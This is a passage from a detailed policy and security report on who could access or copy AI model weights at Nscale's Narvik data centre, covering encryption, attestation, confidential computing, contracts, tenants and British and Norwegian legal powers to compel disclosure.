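The server then decrypts the file, which makes the weights readable in its main memory. Anyone with administrator access to the operating system can copy them from there, as can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the underlying software that divides a machine into virtual ones. Next, the server copies the weights into the memory of its GPUs, usually splitting the model among them. This memory is in the same package as the GPU and is hard to tap physically, but an administrator can use ordinary software to copy its contents back to the server.

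When the tenant has finished with the model, it can dispose of the stored copy by overwriting the disk, shredding it, or destroying every copy of the encryption key. The last method, called cryptographic erasure, makes all encrypted copies unreadable at once, including forgotten backups, but it fails if someone kept the key or a readable copy. Computacenter lists all three methods for Nscale's service.

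The table shows who could read or copy usable weights at each step if the tenant encrypts the file but uses none of the stronger controls described below. "Tenant" means the company that runs the machines, which at Narvik would be Microsoft even if the model belongs to OpenAI.

| Step | Leased space, tenant's own machines | Rented bare metal | Cluster managed by the neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | nobody without the key | nobody without the key | nobody without the key |
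| Storage | tenant; landlord could take an unreadable disk | tenant; neocloud could take an unreadable disk | tenant; neocloud could copy an unreadable file |
| Key release | tenant | tenant; neocloud if it tampered with the server | tenant and neocloud |
| Server memory | tenant | tenant; neocloud if it tampered with the server | tenant and neocloud |
| GPU memory | tenant | tenant; neocloud if it tampered with the server | tenant and neocloud |
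| Disposal | tenant | tenant; neocloud if it gets back readable disks | tenant; neocloud if it kept a key or readable copy |

The main difference between bare metal and leased space is that a neocloud handles a bare-metal server before and after the tenant uses it, whereas a tenant in leased space owns its machines. The landlord could still tamper with those machines, but it would have to break into them without the owner's tools.

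### Controls that move the power to read a model

A model's owner can keep the master key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and does not reveal it. If the HSM is in the owner's building, nobody at the leased site can open a newly delivered model without the owner's cooperation. OpenAI could use an HSM to withhold the next version of a model from Narvik, or to stop servers there from reloading the current one after a break-in, but it could not recall a data key that a server already had. If the link to the HSM fails, a restarted server cannot load the model, so engineers have a reason to keep a spare key on site, which would let someone there open the model without the owner's cooperation.

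An HSM cannot tell by itself whether the server requesting a key is running honest software. Remote attestation supplies that check. As the server starts, each program calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the next program before running it, and a security chip adds the result to a running value:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H\big(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next program})\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two values end to end. Changing one program changes every later value, and software cannot set the value directly. The chip signs the final value with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The key service releases the data key only if the signature is genuine and the value is on an approved list. If an engineer has added a program that copies memory, the value will not be on the list and the server gets no key.

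A correct value shows which programs the server loaded, but those programs may have flaws that an attacker could exploit later. It does not normally show which building the server is in. A review can also easily overlook who maintains the approved list. If Microsoft maintained the list for an OpenAI model, it could approve software that gives Microsoft engineers the weights, even if the master key were in OpenAI's building. Assessors should therefore ask who can change the list as well as who holds the key.

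Attestation alone does not stop the server's legitimate administrators from reading the weights, but confidential computing is meant to. The model runs in a protected virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the hypervisor and the people who run it have access only to ciphertext. Nvidia added a matching mode to its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, in which the GPU blocks outside attempts to read its memory, exchanges encrypted data with the protected virtual machine and signs its own attestation report. The owner can then restrict the data key to protected machines with genuine Nvidia GPUs. An administrator could still switch the model off but could not copy it by ordinary means.

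OpenAI proposed a similar design to the industry in May 2024, in a post called *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt weights for particular GPUs and keep them encrypted until they reached those GPUs. OpenAI has not announced such a design for Norway.

The GPUs at Narvik may not all support confidential computing equally well. In January 2026 Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first rack-scale system with confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between them. Microsoft's second order at Narvik is for Rubin GPUs, so that protection should be available if Nscale installs them in such racks. The first order is for 52,000 GB300 GPUs, which belong to the previous generation. A large model is usually spread over many GPUs, and an assessor should not assume that it would have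 the same protection on the GB300s.

Confidential computing is weakest against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a probe that sits between a server's processor and its memory modules and records the encrypted traffic. The Intel and AMD processors they tested always turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so the researchers could watch for repeats and recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. A few weeks earlier, a group including researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium had published Battering RAM, which uses a $50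 device on an older type of memory to redirect the processor's reads and writes. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to stop.

Both attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also needs administrator rights, but a neocloud could obtain them on its own bare-metal machine by starting a different operating system, for instance during a repair. The attacker would still have to trick the key service into sending a model's key to the forged machine. The results don't transfer directly to Narvik, because GB300 and Vera Rubin systems use Nvidia's own processors with a different kind of memory. The attacks still show that a model owner should not accept confidential computing as a substitute for guards and locked cages. The landlord and supplier of a leased server have the easiest physical access to it, and the owner of the weights wants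 protection from both.

The server's management controller needs its own safeguards. Nscale appears to set up bare-metal servers with Ironic, part of the open-source cloud system OpenStack, since its reposted job advert seeks an engineer to contribute to Ironic and help set its bare-metal strategy. Ironic works through the management controller and can switch a server on, install an operating system, wipe the disks between customers and start a rescue system for repairs. OpenStack's *Security Overview* recommends closing the networks used for these jobs to outsiders, installing signed firmware, checking signatures when a server starts, and blocking the server's own operating system from reaching the controller.

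That last measure mainly protects the provider and its next customer from a tenant who plants hostile firmware. A tenant who distrusts the provider needs either control of the management controller or attestation that covers the controller's firmware. If the tenant also used encrypted disks and a key service that checks attestation, a technician who started a rescue system would get only ciphertext.

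Two-person approval protects against a single employee who abuses their access or loses a password. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that more than one person must approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights. This does not stop two people who collude or an engineer who can change the approval software, and busy colleagues may approve requests without reading them. It works better if the approvers have different employers. If a hardware security module needs four of five key cards, and OpenAI holds three and Microsoft two, neither company can release a model without the other.

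Physical access rules determine who can get close enough to use a probe or take a disk. Typical rules require an escort for visitors, a named reason for opening a rack, cameras on every aisle and the destruction of failed disks on site. Nscale has at least planned for this work, as it has advertised for a manager responsible for physical security at all its owned and colocated data centres. The manager must meet British and international standards and "customer-specific expectations", so a tenant can presumably ask for stricter rules. But a technician authorised to open a server can still do harm inside it, and a guard watching from the aisle may not recognise a probe.

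### What Nscale and Microsoft have published about access

Nscale's clearest statement about model weights is in its *Shared Responsibility Model* for managed AI services, in which customers send requests to models that Nscale runs or train them further. Microsoft is not known to be buying such a service at Narvik. The document makes Nscale responsible for "base model weights & updates", the GPUs and the physical site. Customers are responsible for their prompts, access tokens and software. Nscale and its customers share responsibility for encrypting connections, but the document's matrix has no row for keys or for encrypting stored data. Nscale says its computing, networking and storage products have separate divisions of responsibility, and directs customers to its helpdesk for them.

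Tenants have more control over bare metal, but not full control. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nscale delivers these clusters without preinstalled software such as Kubernetes, a common system for managing jobs across many machines. According to Computacenter's listing, which covers both bare metal and managed services, only Nscale operates the firmware, the low-level network and the core of the platform, so customers cannot change them. If Narvik followed the same pattern, Microsoft would control the operating systems and Nscale would control the firmware.

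Microsoft could well have negotiated different terms, since its orders are large enough to justify them. The October release from Nscale (2025) leaves this unclear because it describes the goods as "NVIDIA AI infrastructure services", which could mean anything from unlocked servers to a managed cluster.

According to Computacenter's listing, Nscale's support teams for the British service are in the UK, with cover at the data centres. The listing mentions Developed Vetting, the British clearance for people with regular access to top-secret material, but does not specify how many staff have it or whether they work for Nscale or Computacenter. Administrators connect through a bastion host, a single guarded entry point to the private network. Customers can see a live record of the supplier's activity, which the supplier keeps for at least 12 months. The record is a useful safeguard if it is complete,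 but it would not show that someone had attached a probe to a server.

Less reassuringly, the listing's login methods for management include "username or password" as well as multi-factor authentication. These may be answers ticked on a procurement form, and a customer should ask which methods Nscale allows for its own administrators.

Nscale's *The Advantages of a Sovereign AI Cloud* describes the company's infrastructure as "operated by local personnel". This may reassure a customer worried about staff logging in from abroad, but a local technician can copy a disk as easily as a foreign one. Nscale's *Sub-processors*, last updated on 15 September 2026, lists outside companies that might handle customers' personal data. Data-centre providers on that list may have "controlled physical access" but no "routine logical access", so they can enter the building but do not normally log in to the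 data. The word "routine" leaves room for exceptions, and the statement is about personal data, which model weights ordinarily are not.

Computacenter states that Nscale encrypts all physical media and encrypts each tenant's storage separately, but does not say who holds the keys for either. The *Shared responsibility model* of Scaleway, a French cloud company, suggests what is normal for bare metal. Under it, customers of Scaleway's bare-metal service for health data are responsible for encrypting that data on disk and on networks. If Microsoft has a similar arrangement at Narvik, it does its own encryption and Nscale has no keys. That seems likely, because Azure already has its own key services, but it would still be unclear whether OpenAI would share control of the keys to its models.

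Microsoft states in its general Azure documents that its engineers have no standing access to customers' data. An engineer who needs access requests it for a limited time, and Microsoft logs what happens. This would be relevant if OpenAI rented machines at Narvik as an Azure customer, because its weights would then be customer data. It is much less clear that the promise covers weights when Microsoft sells an OpenAI model under its licence. In that case the weights are part of Microsoft's service, and the people who install and update the model need some way to handle them. Microsoft has not published how its access rules will apply in the halls it rents from Nscale.

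### How strong the protection would need to be

The usual standard for judging the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

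| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | those agencies' top-priority operations |

A model is only as secure as its least protected copy. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer. A well-guarded data centre in Narvik would not protect a model that someone could copy from a laptop in San Francisco. Likewise, a developer with excellent security at home makes its model less secure by sending a copy to a weaker site.

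Nobody outside the companies can assign Narvik a security level, but the scale shows which protections to ask for. At SL3, the site would have to withstand insiders, who will work for at least three employers, Nscale, Nordscale and Microsoft, so vetting by Microsoft alone would not be enough. Remote attestation, tight control of the management controllers and approval by more than one company help because they limit what any one employee can do.

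*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turned RAND's top security level, SL5, into a first set of requirements. It concentrated on measures that take years to plan, such as building facilities and buying hardware. At Narvik, Hent has already started on the halls and Microsoft has ordered the GPUs, so if Nscale did not plan for SL5 from the start, reaching it later could mean rebuilding or replacing part of the site. None of the companies has claimed to be aiming for SL5 there. The level is still an ambition in the United States too, where Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it.

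RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) introduced a second scale that readers could confuse with the first. The paper covers the methods and know-how behind AI systems, with 44 kinds of attack and five "insight security levels". It adapts the earlier framework but does not revise the levels for weights. The new scale matters less at a site that only runs finished models, because the most valuable know-how is in developers' heads, documents and research code. If a supplier quotes a level for Narvik, an assessor should check which scale it comes from.

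### What is known about Narvik

In the table, "disclosed" means a company has publicly stated the fact, "inferable" means the evidence makes one answer likely, and "unknown" means the published evidence does not favour any answer strongly enough to rely on it.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site? | Nscale | disclosed |
| Who manages the building? | Nordscale Operations | disclosed |
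| Who owns the GPUs? | Nscale or a subsidiary | inferable |
| Who has administrator access to the servers? | Microsoft | inferable |
| Who encrypts the disks? | Microsoft | inferable |
| Who controls the management controllers after handover? | Nscale or Microsoft | unknown |
| Which models will be there? | not stated | unknown |
| Who holds the master keys for those models? | not stated | unknown |
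| Who keeps the list of approved software? | not stated | unknown |
| Will the GPUs run in confidential mode? | not stated | unknown |
| Who destroys failed disks? | not stated | unknown |

Microsoft's probable administrator access is the most important entry for a model's owner. Without confidential computing, it would let Microsoft copy any model that it loads at Narvik, whoever holds the master key. For a model that Microsoft does not already have under its licence, the answers to these questions would decide who has custody:

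1. For Microsoft: which company's key service releases the data key for each model, and where are the HSMs?
2. For Microsoft: who can change the list of approved software, and must the model's owner agree?
3. For Microsoft: do the GB300 and Rubin machines both run in confidential mode, and does the model's owner check their attestation reports itself?
4. For the model's owner: does anyone else have a spare copy of the keys, for emergencies or for restarting servers when a link fails?
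5. For Nscale: who controls the management controllers and their firmware after Microsoft accepts the servers?
6. For Nscale and Nordscale: which employees and contractors may open a server, who must be present, and can the tenant see the records?
7. For Nscale and Microsoft: who removes a failed disk or server, and does it leave the building before someone has destroyed or erased it?

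## What the published contracts and terms say about custody

Nscale's contracts with its tenants probably settle who may log in to the servers and who erases the disks, but the public parts mostly concern money, deadlines and the right to terminate. OpenAI's and Microsoft's standard customer terms protect customers' data and reserve ownership of the models, but don't commit either company to keeping the weights in a particular country.

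### How to search Nscale's filings

Nscale filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 18 September 2026 and amended it on 12 November. The exhibits are more useful than the main text for questions about custody, because companies attach their important contracts and loan agreements there. US rules normally let a company leave out ordinary customer contracts, but not one on which its business substantially depends. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale also warned in the prospectus that losing one or a few of its top customers would harm its business. Nscale would therefore find it hard to argue that it can leave out the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts.

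An attached contract is rarely complete. A company may remove terms that it treats as private and that are not material to investors, marking each cut with brackets, and it may leave out whole schedules if it lists them. Security requirements are often in a schedule, so a listed title such as "Data Centre Security Standards" would show that the parties had agreed on security terms, but not what those terms were.

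Nscale submitted a draft before its public filing in September, and the SEC lists drafts and their exhibits separately. The most informative exhibit so far on Nscale's tenants, a loan agreement with Macquarie Bank, came with the draft, so anyone who searched only the public filing could have missed it. Nscale may add more exhibits in amendments until it lists its shares.

These search terms should find most of the clauses that bear on weights:

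| Search for | What a match could settle |
|---|---|
| "customer data", "confidential information" | whether the definition covers model weights |
| "administrator", "root", "BMC" (the management controller) | who may log in to the servers or control them remotely |
| "legal process", "compelled", "subpoena" | whether the supplier must warn the tenant about an order |
| "collateral", "step-in", "direct agreement" | what the lenders may take over, and on what notice |
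| "termination", "sanitization", "return of equipment" | who erases the disks, and by when |
| "governing law" | which law decides a dispute between the parties |

Press accounts cannot replace this search. 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* and the ServerNews report both give amounts, deadlines and termination rights from the prospectus, but mention no clause on weights, keys or administrator access. Both were written for investors, so the omission is only weak evidence about what the exhibits contain.

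### What the Anthropic contract shows

Little is public about Microsoft's contracts, including those for Narvik, beyond their total value, signing dates and end date. More is public about the Anthropic contract, but it concerns West Virginia. It is therefore evidence of how an AI developer contracts with Nscale, not of where any model runs in Europe.

Aker did not name the customer when it told the stock exchange in August that Nscale had won a contract worth about $45 billion, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that it was Anthropic, and Nscale then named Anthropic in the September prospectus. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that Anthropic described extensive commitments to Nscale in its own prospectus in October. An assessor can therefore compare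 two filings about the same contract from companies with different risks to disclose.

Anthropic is to get about 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in the first of three buildings on the Monarch campus, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. The price suggests that it is renting machines as well as space:

$$\frac{\$44{,}600\ \text{million}}{460\ \text{MW}} \approx \$97\ \text{million per MW}$$

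The Narvik loan, which probably pays for buildings, power and cooling, comes to about $7 million per megawatt. If Nscale supplies the GPUs at Monarch, its staff will handle each server before Anthropic loads a model on it. They will probably do the same for Microsoft at Narvik.

李, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic's contract with Nscale sets milestones and strict standards for continuous supply of computing power, and that the contract could end if Nscale misses them. ServerNews added that Anthropic may be able to terminate without liability if Nscale delivers late, even because of a supply-chain delay.

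If Anthropic left because the building was late, it would have no weights there to recover. If it left because of repeated outages, its models would already be on Nscale's machines. The exit terms, which are not public, would then determine how long Anthropic could keep the servers running while it moved its work and erased the disks.

The supply standards could also work against security. A company that can lose a $44.6 billion contract over downtime wants to repair servers quickly, which is easier if its engineers can use the management controllers remotely and enter a hall without waiting for an escort. A tenant could remove this conflict by agreeing not to count time spent on its security checks as downtime.

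Anthropic also has a right to negotiate for the other two buildings. ServerNews reported that it used that right for the second building on 29 September, starting 60 days of good-faith talks, which ended on 28 November unless the companies extended them. If they sign a deal for the second building, Anthropic has 15 working days to ask for the third, which would start another 60 days of talks. As the only tenant of all three, Anthropic could reasonably ask to approve everyone who enters the campus, whereas a tenant of one building would have to share the gates, guards and perhaps network cables with other tenants.

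The lenders' rights at Monarch may still be open to negotiation, because Nscale had no financing agreement for the project when it amended its prospectus. If they are, Anthropic could try to agree with the lenders in advance on what would happen to its disks after a default, since a tenant has more influence before the loan is signed.

### ByteDance at Glomfjord

Nscale's prospectus does not name its largest customer of 2025. The Macquarie loan agreement, filed as an exhibit, names a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a company in Singapore. The $105 million loan finances 2,304 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Glomfjord, Nscale's older site in northern Norway. The parties signed the loan agreement on 12 June 2025 and restated it on 22 September 2025.

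Neither document mentions ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Dina, the Financial Times reported on 23 September 2026 that Spring was a ByteDance subsidiary and had brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* put Spring's share at $24 million out of $33 million. It also reported that the information emerged only with the filing, which is not quite right, because Bloomberg's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) had described a pending partnership 17 months earlier, based on a document for investors. The loan agreement added the site, the number of GPUs and the name of the contracting company.

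Spring's GPUs would have taken up most of the working part of Glomfjord. At the 2.17 kW per GPU that Nscale planned for the newer GB300 at Loughton:

$$2{,}304 \times 2.17\ \text{kW} \approx 5.0\ \text{MW}$$

The real figure is probably somewhat lower, since a B200 uses less power, but it is still most of the 6.4 MW reported as running at the site, so any other tenant would have been small by comparison. If ByteDance used the GPUs to run its models as well as to train them, as planned in Bloomberg's investor document, the weights at Glomfjord were those of Chinese models.

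The Financial Times reported that the arrangement was legal. ByteDance could not buy these GPUs for use in China, but it could rent them abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that Nscale had an outside firm do due diligence on both Spring and ByteDance. New US licensing rules of 19 November 2026 may affect whether such rentals can continue.

Because of who owns Spring, Macquarie also required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the GPUs and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls. An operator can do some of this without logging in to a tenant's servers, by measuring power use, heat and network traffic. Training a large model keeps many GPUs busy at a fairly steady rate for weeks, while the load from answering requests rises and falls with users' waking hours. These measurements can suggest what kind of work a tenant is doing, but they don't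 reveal the weights and usually can't identify the model.

Nscale's engineers may have had administrator access at Glomfjord, which would also have let them inspect the software and files. It is unclear which kind of monitoring Macquarie meant, and Nscale could have used either to meet a duty to report anomalies.

Nscale owed this duty to its lender, which is awkward for a model's owner. Spring might not have found the duty in its own contract unless Nscale had copied it there. Other lenders may have asked for something similar. Nscale (2026) announced in February that funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx were leading a $1.4 billion loan "backed by GPUs" for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. Some lenders therefore have a claim on GPUs in Norway, though it's unclear whether those include the ones for Narvik. If the lenders took possession of a server after a default,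 they might also get the disks inside it.

Nscale's other tenants remain hard to identify. Nscale again did not name its largest customer, which provided 52% of revenue, or about $73 million, in the first half of 2026, according to Fortune's reading of the prospectus, which Dina cites. That customer may or may not be Spring, whose share of revenue Nscale has said will fall below 20% as other contracts begin.

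On 1 December the Financial Times reported that Nscale had made further agreements with Chinese customers, worth about $3 billion and covering at least 30 MW. Most of that capacity is at a 24 MW site in Indonesia for Tencent, another Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. The same article says ByteDance also uses Nscale's data centres in Iceland. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people and internal documents, and Reuters wrote in *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA* that it could not immediately verify the report.

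None of this gives ByteDance access to another tenant's weights. ByteDance's Norwegian GPUs are reportedly at Glomfjord, and Microsoft's orders probably take up all the capacity at Narvik. But Nscale may use the same engineers, login systems or management network at several sites, and a weakness in any of these could affect tenants in different buildings. A company considering an Nscale site should ask how Nscale separates its tenants, because the company may not be able to find out who the other tenants are.

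### What OpenAI's and Microsoft's customer terms protect

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 set a pattern that AI companies still commonly follow. Customers keep their rights in their input and own the output. OpenAI owns the service and promises a security programme to protect it and the customers' content. Customers may not try to extract a model, for example by collecting enough answers to reconstruct it. The terms protect the weights from customers but let OpenAI choose where to keep the weights and who else may hold a copy.

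OpenAI's policy on government requests likewise covers user data, such as conversations and account details, but not model weights. It explains which legal documents OpenAI expects before it hands over each kind of user data. If a government demanded a copy of a model, the policy would not commit OpenAI to resisting, telling customers or counting the demand in its transparency reports.

Microsoft's Services Agreement for consumers mentions model weights only to restrict the user. Since September 2023, it has forbidden people to use Microsoft's AI services to work out or extract the weights of the underlying models.

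Microsoft's standard data protection addendum for business customers is more useful because its definition of customer data includes software, as well as text and images, that the customer supplies through the service. An AI developer that rents Azure machines and uploads its own model could reasonably argue that the weights qualify. If so, Microsoft would have to try to redirect a law-enforcement demand for them to the developer. If Microsoft were still legally compelled to comply, it would have to notify the developer, unless the law forbade that. Microsoft also promises not to give third parties the platform encryption keys that protect customer data.

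These protections, like Microsoft's limits on its engineers' access, probably don't extend to the weights of an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells under its own licence. OpenAI has very probably negotiated terms with Microsoft that differ from the standard ones, but the published summaries of those terms don't cover government demands for weights.

Both companies also promise that a customer's fine-tuned model is for that customer alone. This does not give customers custody of the new or altered weights that fine-tuning produces, though they may read it that way. They can run the model and delete it but cannot download the complete weights, and they depend on the provider to keep other people out.

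### Secrecy or a gap

Companies keep many of these details secret for ordinary reasons. Publishing which buildings hold a model and where its key service runs would help a thief. Nscale also has commercial reasons to protect its tenants' names, as the first announcement of the Anthropic contract shows. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, and few of them buy shares based on who administers a server. Microsoft may well have demanded strict custody clauses that the public will never read.

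Glomfjord is the best argument against leaving the matter there. Macquarie learned who owned the tenant and obtained a duty to monitor it. The public did not learn how many GPUs the tenant had, or where, until about 15 months after the parties signed the loan. Nscale broke no rule by keeping quiet, but governments plainly cared about this information, and a private lender knew more than a careful reader could learn from Nscale's public statements.

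If someone copies the weights, the loss falls on OpenAI, which owns them. But someone with administrator access can usually change a model as well as copy it, and a bank whose model has been altered may get wrong answers without noticing. Whoever controls the weights also decides whether the service keeps running, so a ministry that chose a British site because jurisdiction mattered would need to know who controls them.

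Companies have good security reasons to withhold the location of an encryption-key service or the procedure for opening a server cage, but only weak ones to withhold which company has administrator access or whether the model's owner must approve the release of a key. Knowing that Microsoft administers its own servers would hardly help an attacker. Companies could publish these roles and show customers the technical details under a confidentiality agreement. Governments could ask for the same information when they offer help to a site, as Britain could under its Data Centre Covenant.

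### Clauses to ask for

A model's owner or a tenant should look for these clauses in a hosting contract, and ask for any that are missing:

1. Definition. "Customer data" includes model weights, fine-tuned and compressed versions of them, backups, encryption keys and anything in a server's memory.
2. Location. The contract lists the countries and buildings where copies may exist, and the tenant must approve any addition.
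3. Access. The supplier has no accounts on the tenant's servers. It uses the management controllers only for agreed tasks, and the tenant receives the logs.
4. Monitoring. The supplier lists what it measures and who receives the results, including lenders and insurers. It may not inspect files or memory.
5. Government orders. The supplier notifies the tenant unless the law forbids it, refers the authority to the tenant where it can, and discloses no more than the law requires.
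6. Default and sale. Lenders must give the tenant notice, and time to erase its disks, before they take or sell any equipment. The tenant may reject certain buyers of the site.
7. Repairs. Time spent on the tenant's security checks does not count as downtime, and failed disks stay in the building until someone has destroyed them.
8. Exit. The tenant can keep using the machines for a fixed period after termination, whatever the cause. The supplier then confirms in writing that it holds no copies or keys.
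9. Subcontractors. Everyone who can enter the halls has the same duties, and the tenant may pass its inspection and notification rights on to the model's owner.

The lenders need to sign the sixth clause because a promise from Nscale alone might not bind them. The ninth clause would have to cover Nordscale at Narvik, and OpenAI would depend on that clause if it reached the site only through Microsoft.

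A bank or ministry that buys access to a model does not negotiate a hosting contract. But it can ask its supplier to confirm in writing which company has administrator access to the servers, and whether the supplier would tell customers if a government or lender took control of the model they use.

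## Whom a British or Norwegian order could reach

A court or ministry that wants a model's weights must order a particular company or person to produce them, and the recipient can hand over only what it can reach. At Narvik, Nscale could hand over a disk but very probably couldn't read it, while Microsoft could probably produce a working copy of any model it ran there. The main evidence-gathering powers in Britain and Norway are broad enough to cover weights, so the outcome depends mostly on who receives the order.

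### What each company could hand over

The table assumes that Microsoft rents bare metal at Narvik, encrypts its own disks and doesn't use confidential computing.

| Order served on | Building | Encrypted disk | Running machine | Usable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale or Nordscale | yes | yes | can open the rack or cut the power, but has no login | no |
| Microsoft | no | yes | yes | yes, for any model it runs there |
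| OpenAI | no | only if it rents the machine | only if it rents the machine | yes, from its own copies elsewhere |

An order to Nscale or Nordscale gets investigators into the building and to the right rack. They could take a server away, but without power it would lose its working copy of the weights. Keeping a 170 kW rack running during an hour's drive would take the batteries of two or three electric cars and a supply of coolant. Investigators can therefore use a running machine only on site, with help from someone who can log in, and that person will very probably work for Microsoft.

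OpenAI has no known staff or property at Narvik, but it can presumably hand over any of its models from copies in the United States. Whether it would have to depends on how much power the authority issuing the order has over the company. OpenAI has an office in London where a British court order could be served, though the employees there may have no access to the weights.

An order's reach also depends on which company it names. A Norwegian court can easily reach Nscale Norway AS, but the ultimate parent, Nscale Limited, is in London. In a 2021 case about the American engineering company KBR, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its document powers against a foreign company with no presence in Britain. The court accepted that a British company might have to produce documents it keeps abroad. Police production orders fall under a different statute, but the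 ruling suggests that a British authority could at least try to reach a disk at Narvik through Nscale's headquarters.

### Whether the powers cover weights

Laws written for telephone and internet companies usually cover communications and data about users, and model weights are neither. Norway's Electronic Communications Act, for example, requires companies that run public communications networks and services to build them so that the authorities can get the information about end-users and their communications that the law entitles them to. This duty does not extend to data-centre operators. Powers to collect evidence are much broader.

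Loughton and Cobalt Park are in England, where police can ask a judge under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 to order whoever possesses confidential business material to produce it. The material must be likely to be valuable evidence of an indictable offence (one serious enough for a jury trial), and the holder must produce electronic material in a form that people can read or readily make readable. An order can cover model weights if they are such evidence, and a company that had the key could hardly comply by handing over an encrypted file.

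An equipment interference warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets intelligence agencies or police hack equipment to obtain communications, data about the equipment or "any other information", which is broad enough to include model weights. A judicial commissioner must approve the warrant. Telecommunications operators, which probably include cloud companies, must give whatever help is practicable and keep the warrant secret.

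Once British authorities lawfully hold encrypted data, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 also lets them require anyone who has the key to make the data readable or, in some cases, to surrender the key. For data held by an American company, a British judge can make an overseas production order under a treaty with the United States that took effect in October 2022. The treaty concerns data that a provider stores or processes for a user, so it fits a model that Microsoft stores for OpenAI better than one that OpenAI stores for itself.

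Norwegian police can seize "things" that may be evidence. According to a January 2025 Norwegian Government consultation paper, the courts interpret that word broadly, to include electronically stored information. The police need reasonable suspicion that somebody committed an offence, and they must be able to take possession of the thing. If they can't take possession of it, section 210 of the Criminal Procedure Act lets a court order the possessor to hand it over, provided the possessor would have to testify in the case.

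The one protection these rules give the owner of a closed model is that prosecutors can't seize trade secrets on their own authority. A court has to weigh the interests on both sides and find that access is necessary. Norwegian law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The weights of a closed frontier model would almost certainly qualify.

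Norwegian police can also read data covertly, but their power is narrower than the British warrant. Telenor's *Authority Request Legal Overview* (2017) says the police may enter only specific systems the suspect controls, or accounts the suspect controls or probably uses. They could read a suspect's chatbot account this way without gaining access to the model.

Norway's Security Act is meant to protect the state, so an authority can use it without suspecting a crime. A ministry must bring a company under the act if the company controls information or infrastructure vital to fundamental national functions (Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security, *Act relating to national security (Security Act)*, 2018, English translation). Supervisors may then demand access to the company's information and systems, but they may use what they learn only for supervision and protective security. If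 a ministry brought Microsoft's operation at Narvik under the act, this power could plausibly cover model weights on its servers.

Section 2-5 of the same act goes further and allows the government, formally the King in Council, to make "necessary decisions" to prevent activities that may threaten national security, even if other laws permit them. The wording most naturally supports an order to stop something, such as moving a model abroad or running it. It is unclear whether the government could use the section to demand a copy of the weights, since handing them over would have to be a way of preventing the threat.

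No British or Norwegian authority is publicly known to have ordered anyone to hand over a frontier model's weights. For Britain, this is only weak evidence that no such order has been made, because the recipient of an interference warrant is not allowed to disclose it.

The nearest Norwegian precedent is the Supreme Court's *HR-2019-610-A* (2019). Investigators suspected an unknown person of inflating play counts for certain tracks, and searched the Oslo office of Tidal Music, a music streaming service that was not a suspect. With help from the company's technical director, they downloaded source code from an Amazon server in the United States. Tidal argued that this violated American sovereignty.

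The court allowed the search. It found that no treaty or settled international custom prohibited the search, and it relied on the particular facts. The police had acted in Norway against a Norwegian company, Tidal, using login details the company gave them. Tidal could have fetched the data itself at any time, and the original stayed unchanged on the American server. Other countries differed, and in Sweden the prevailing view at the time was that police could not open an online account if the servers might be abroad, even with valid login details.

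Source code, like model weights, is secret, valuable and easy to copy. The case therefore suggests that a Norwegian court would not refuse an order for weights merely because they were stored abroad, if a company in Norway could retrieve them.

### What Norway requires of data-centre operators

Norway has regulated data centres under the Electronic Communications Act since 1 January 2025. The communications authority, Nkom, supervises them. Nkom's English translation, *Electronic Communications Act (Ekom Act)* (2024), defines an operator as anyone who sells access to data-centre services, such as housing, power and cooling for computers, or who runs a data centre above a certain size. *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), a regulation from the digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), set that size at 0.5 MW of subscribed power, and Narvik's first 100 MW is 200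 times that threshold.

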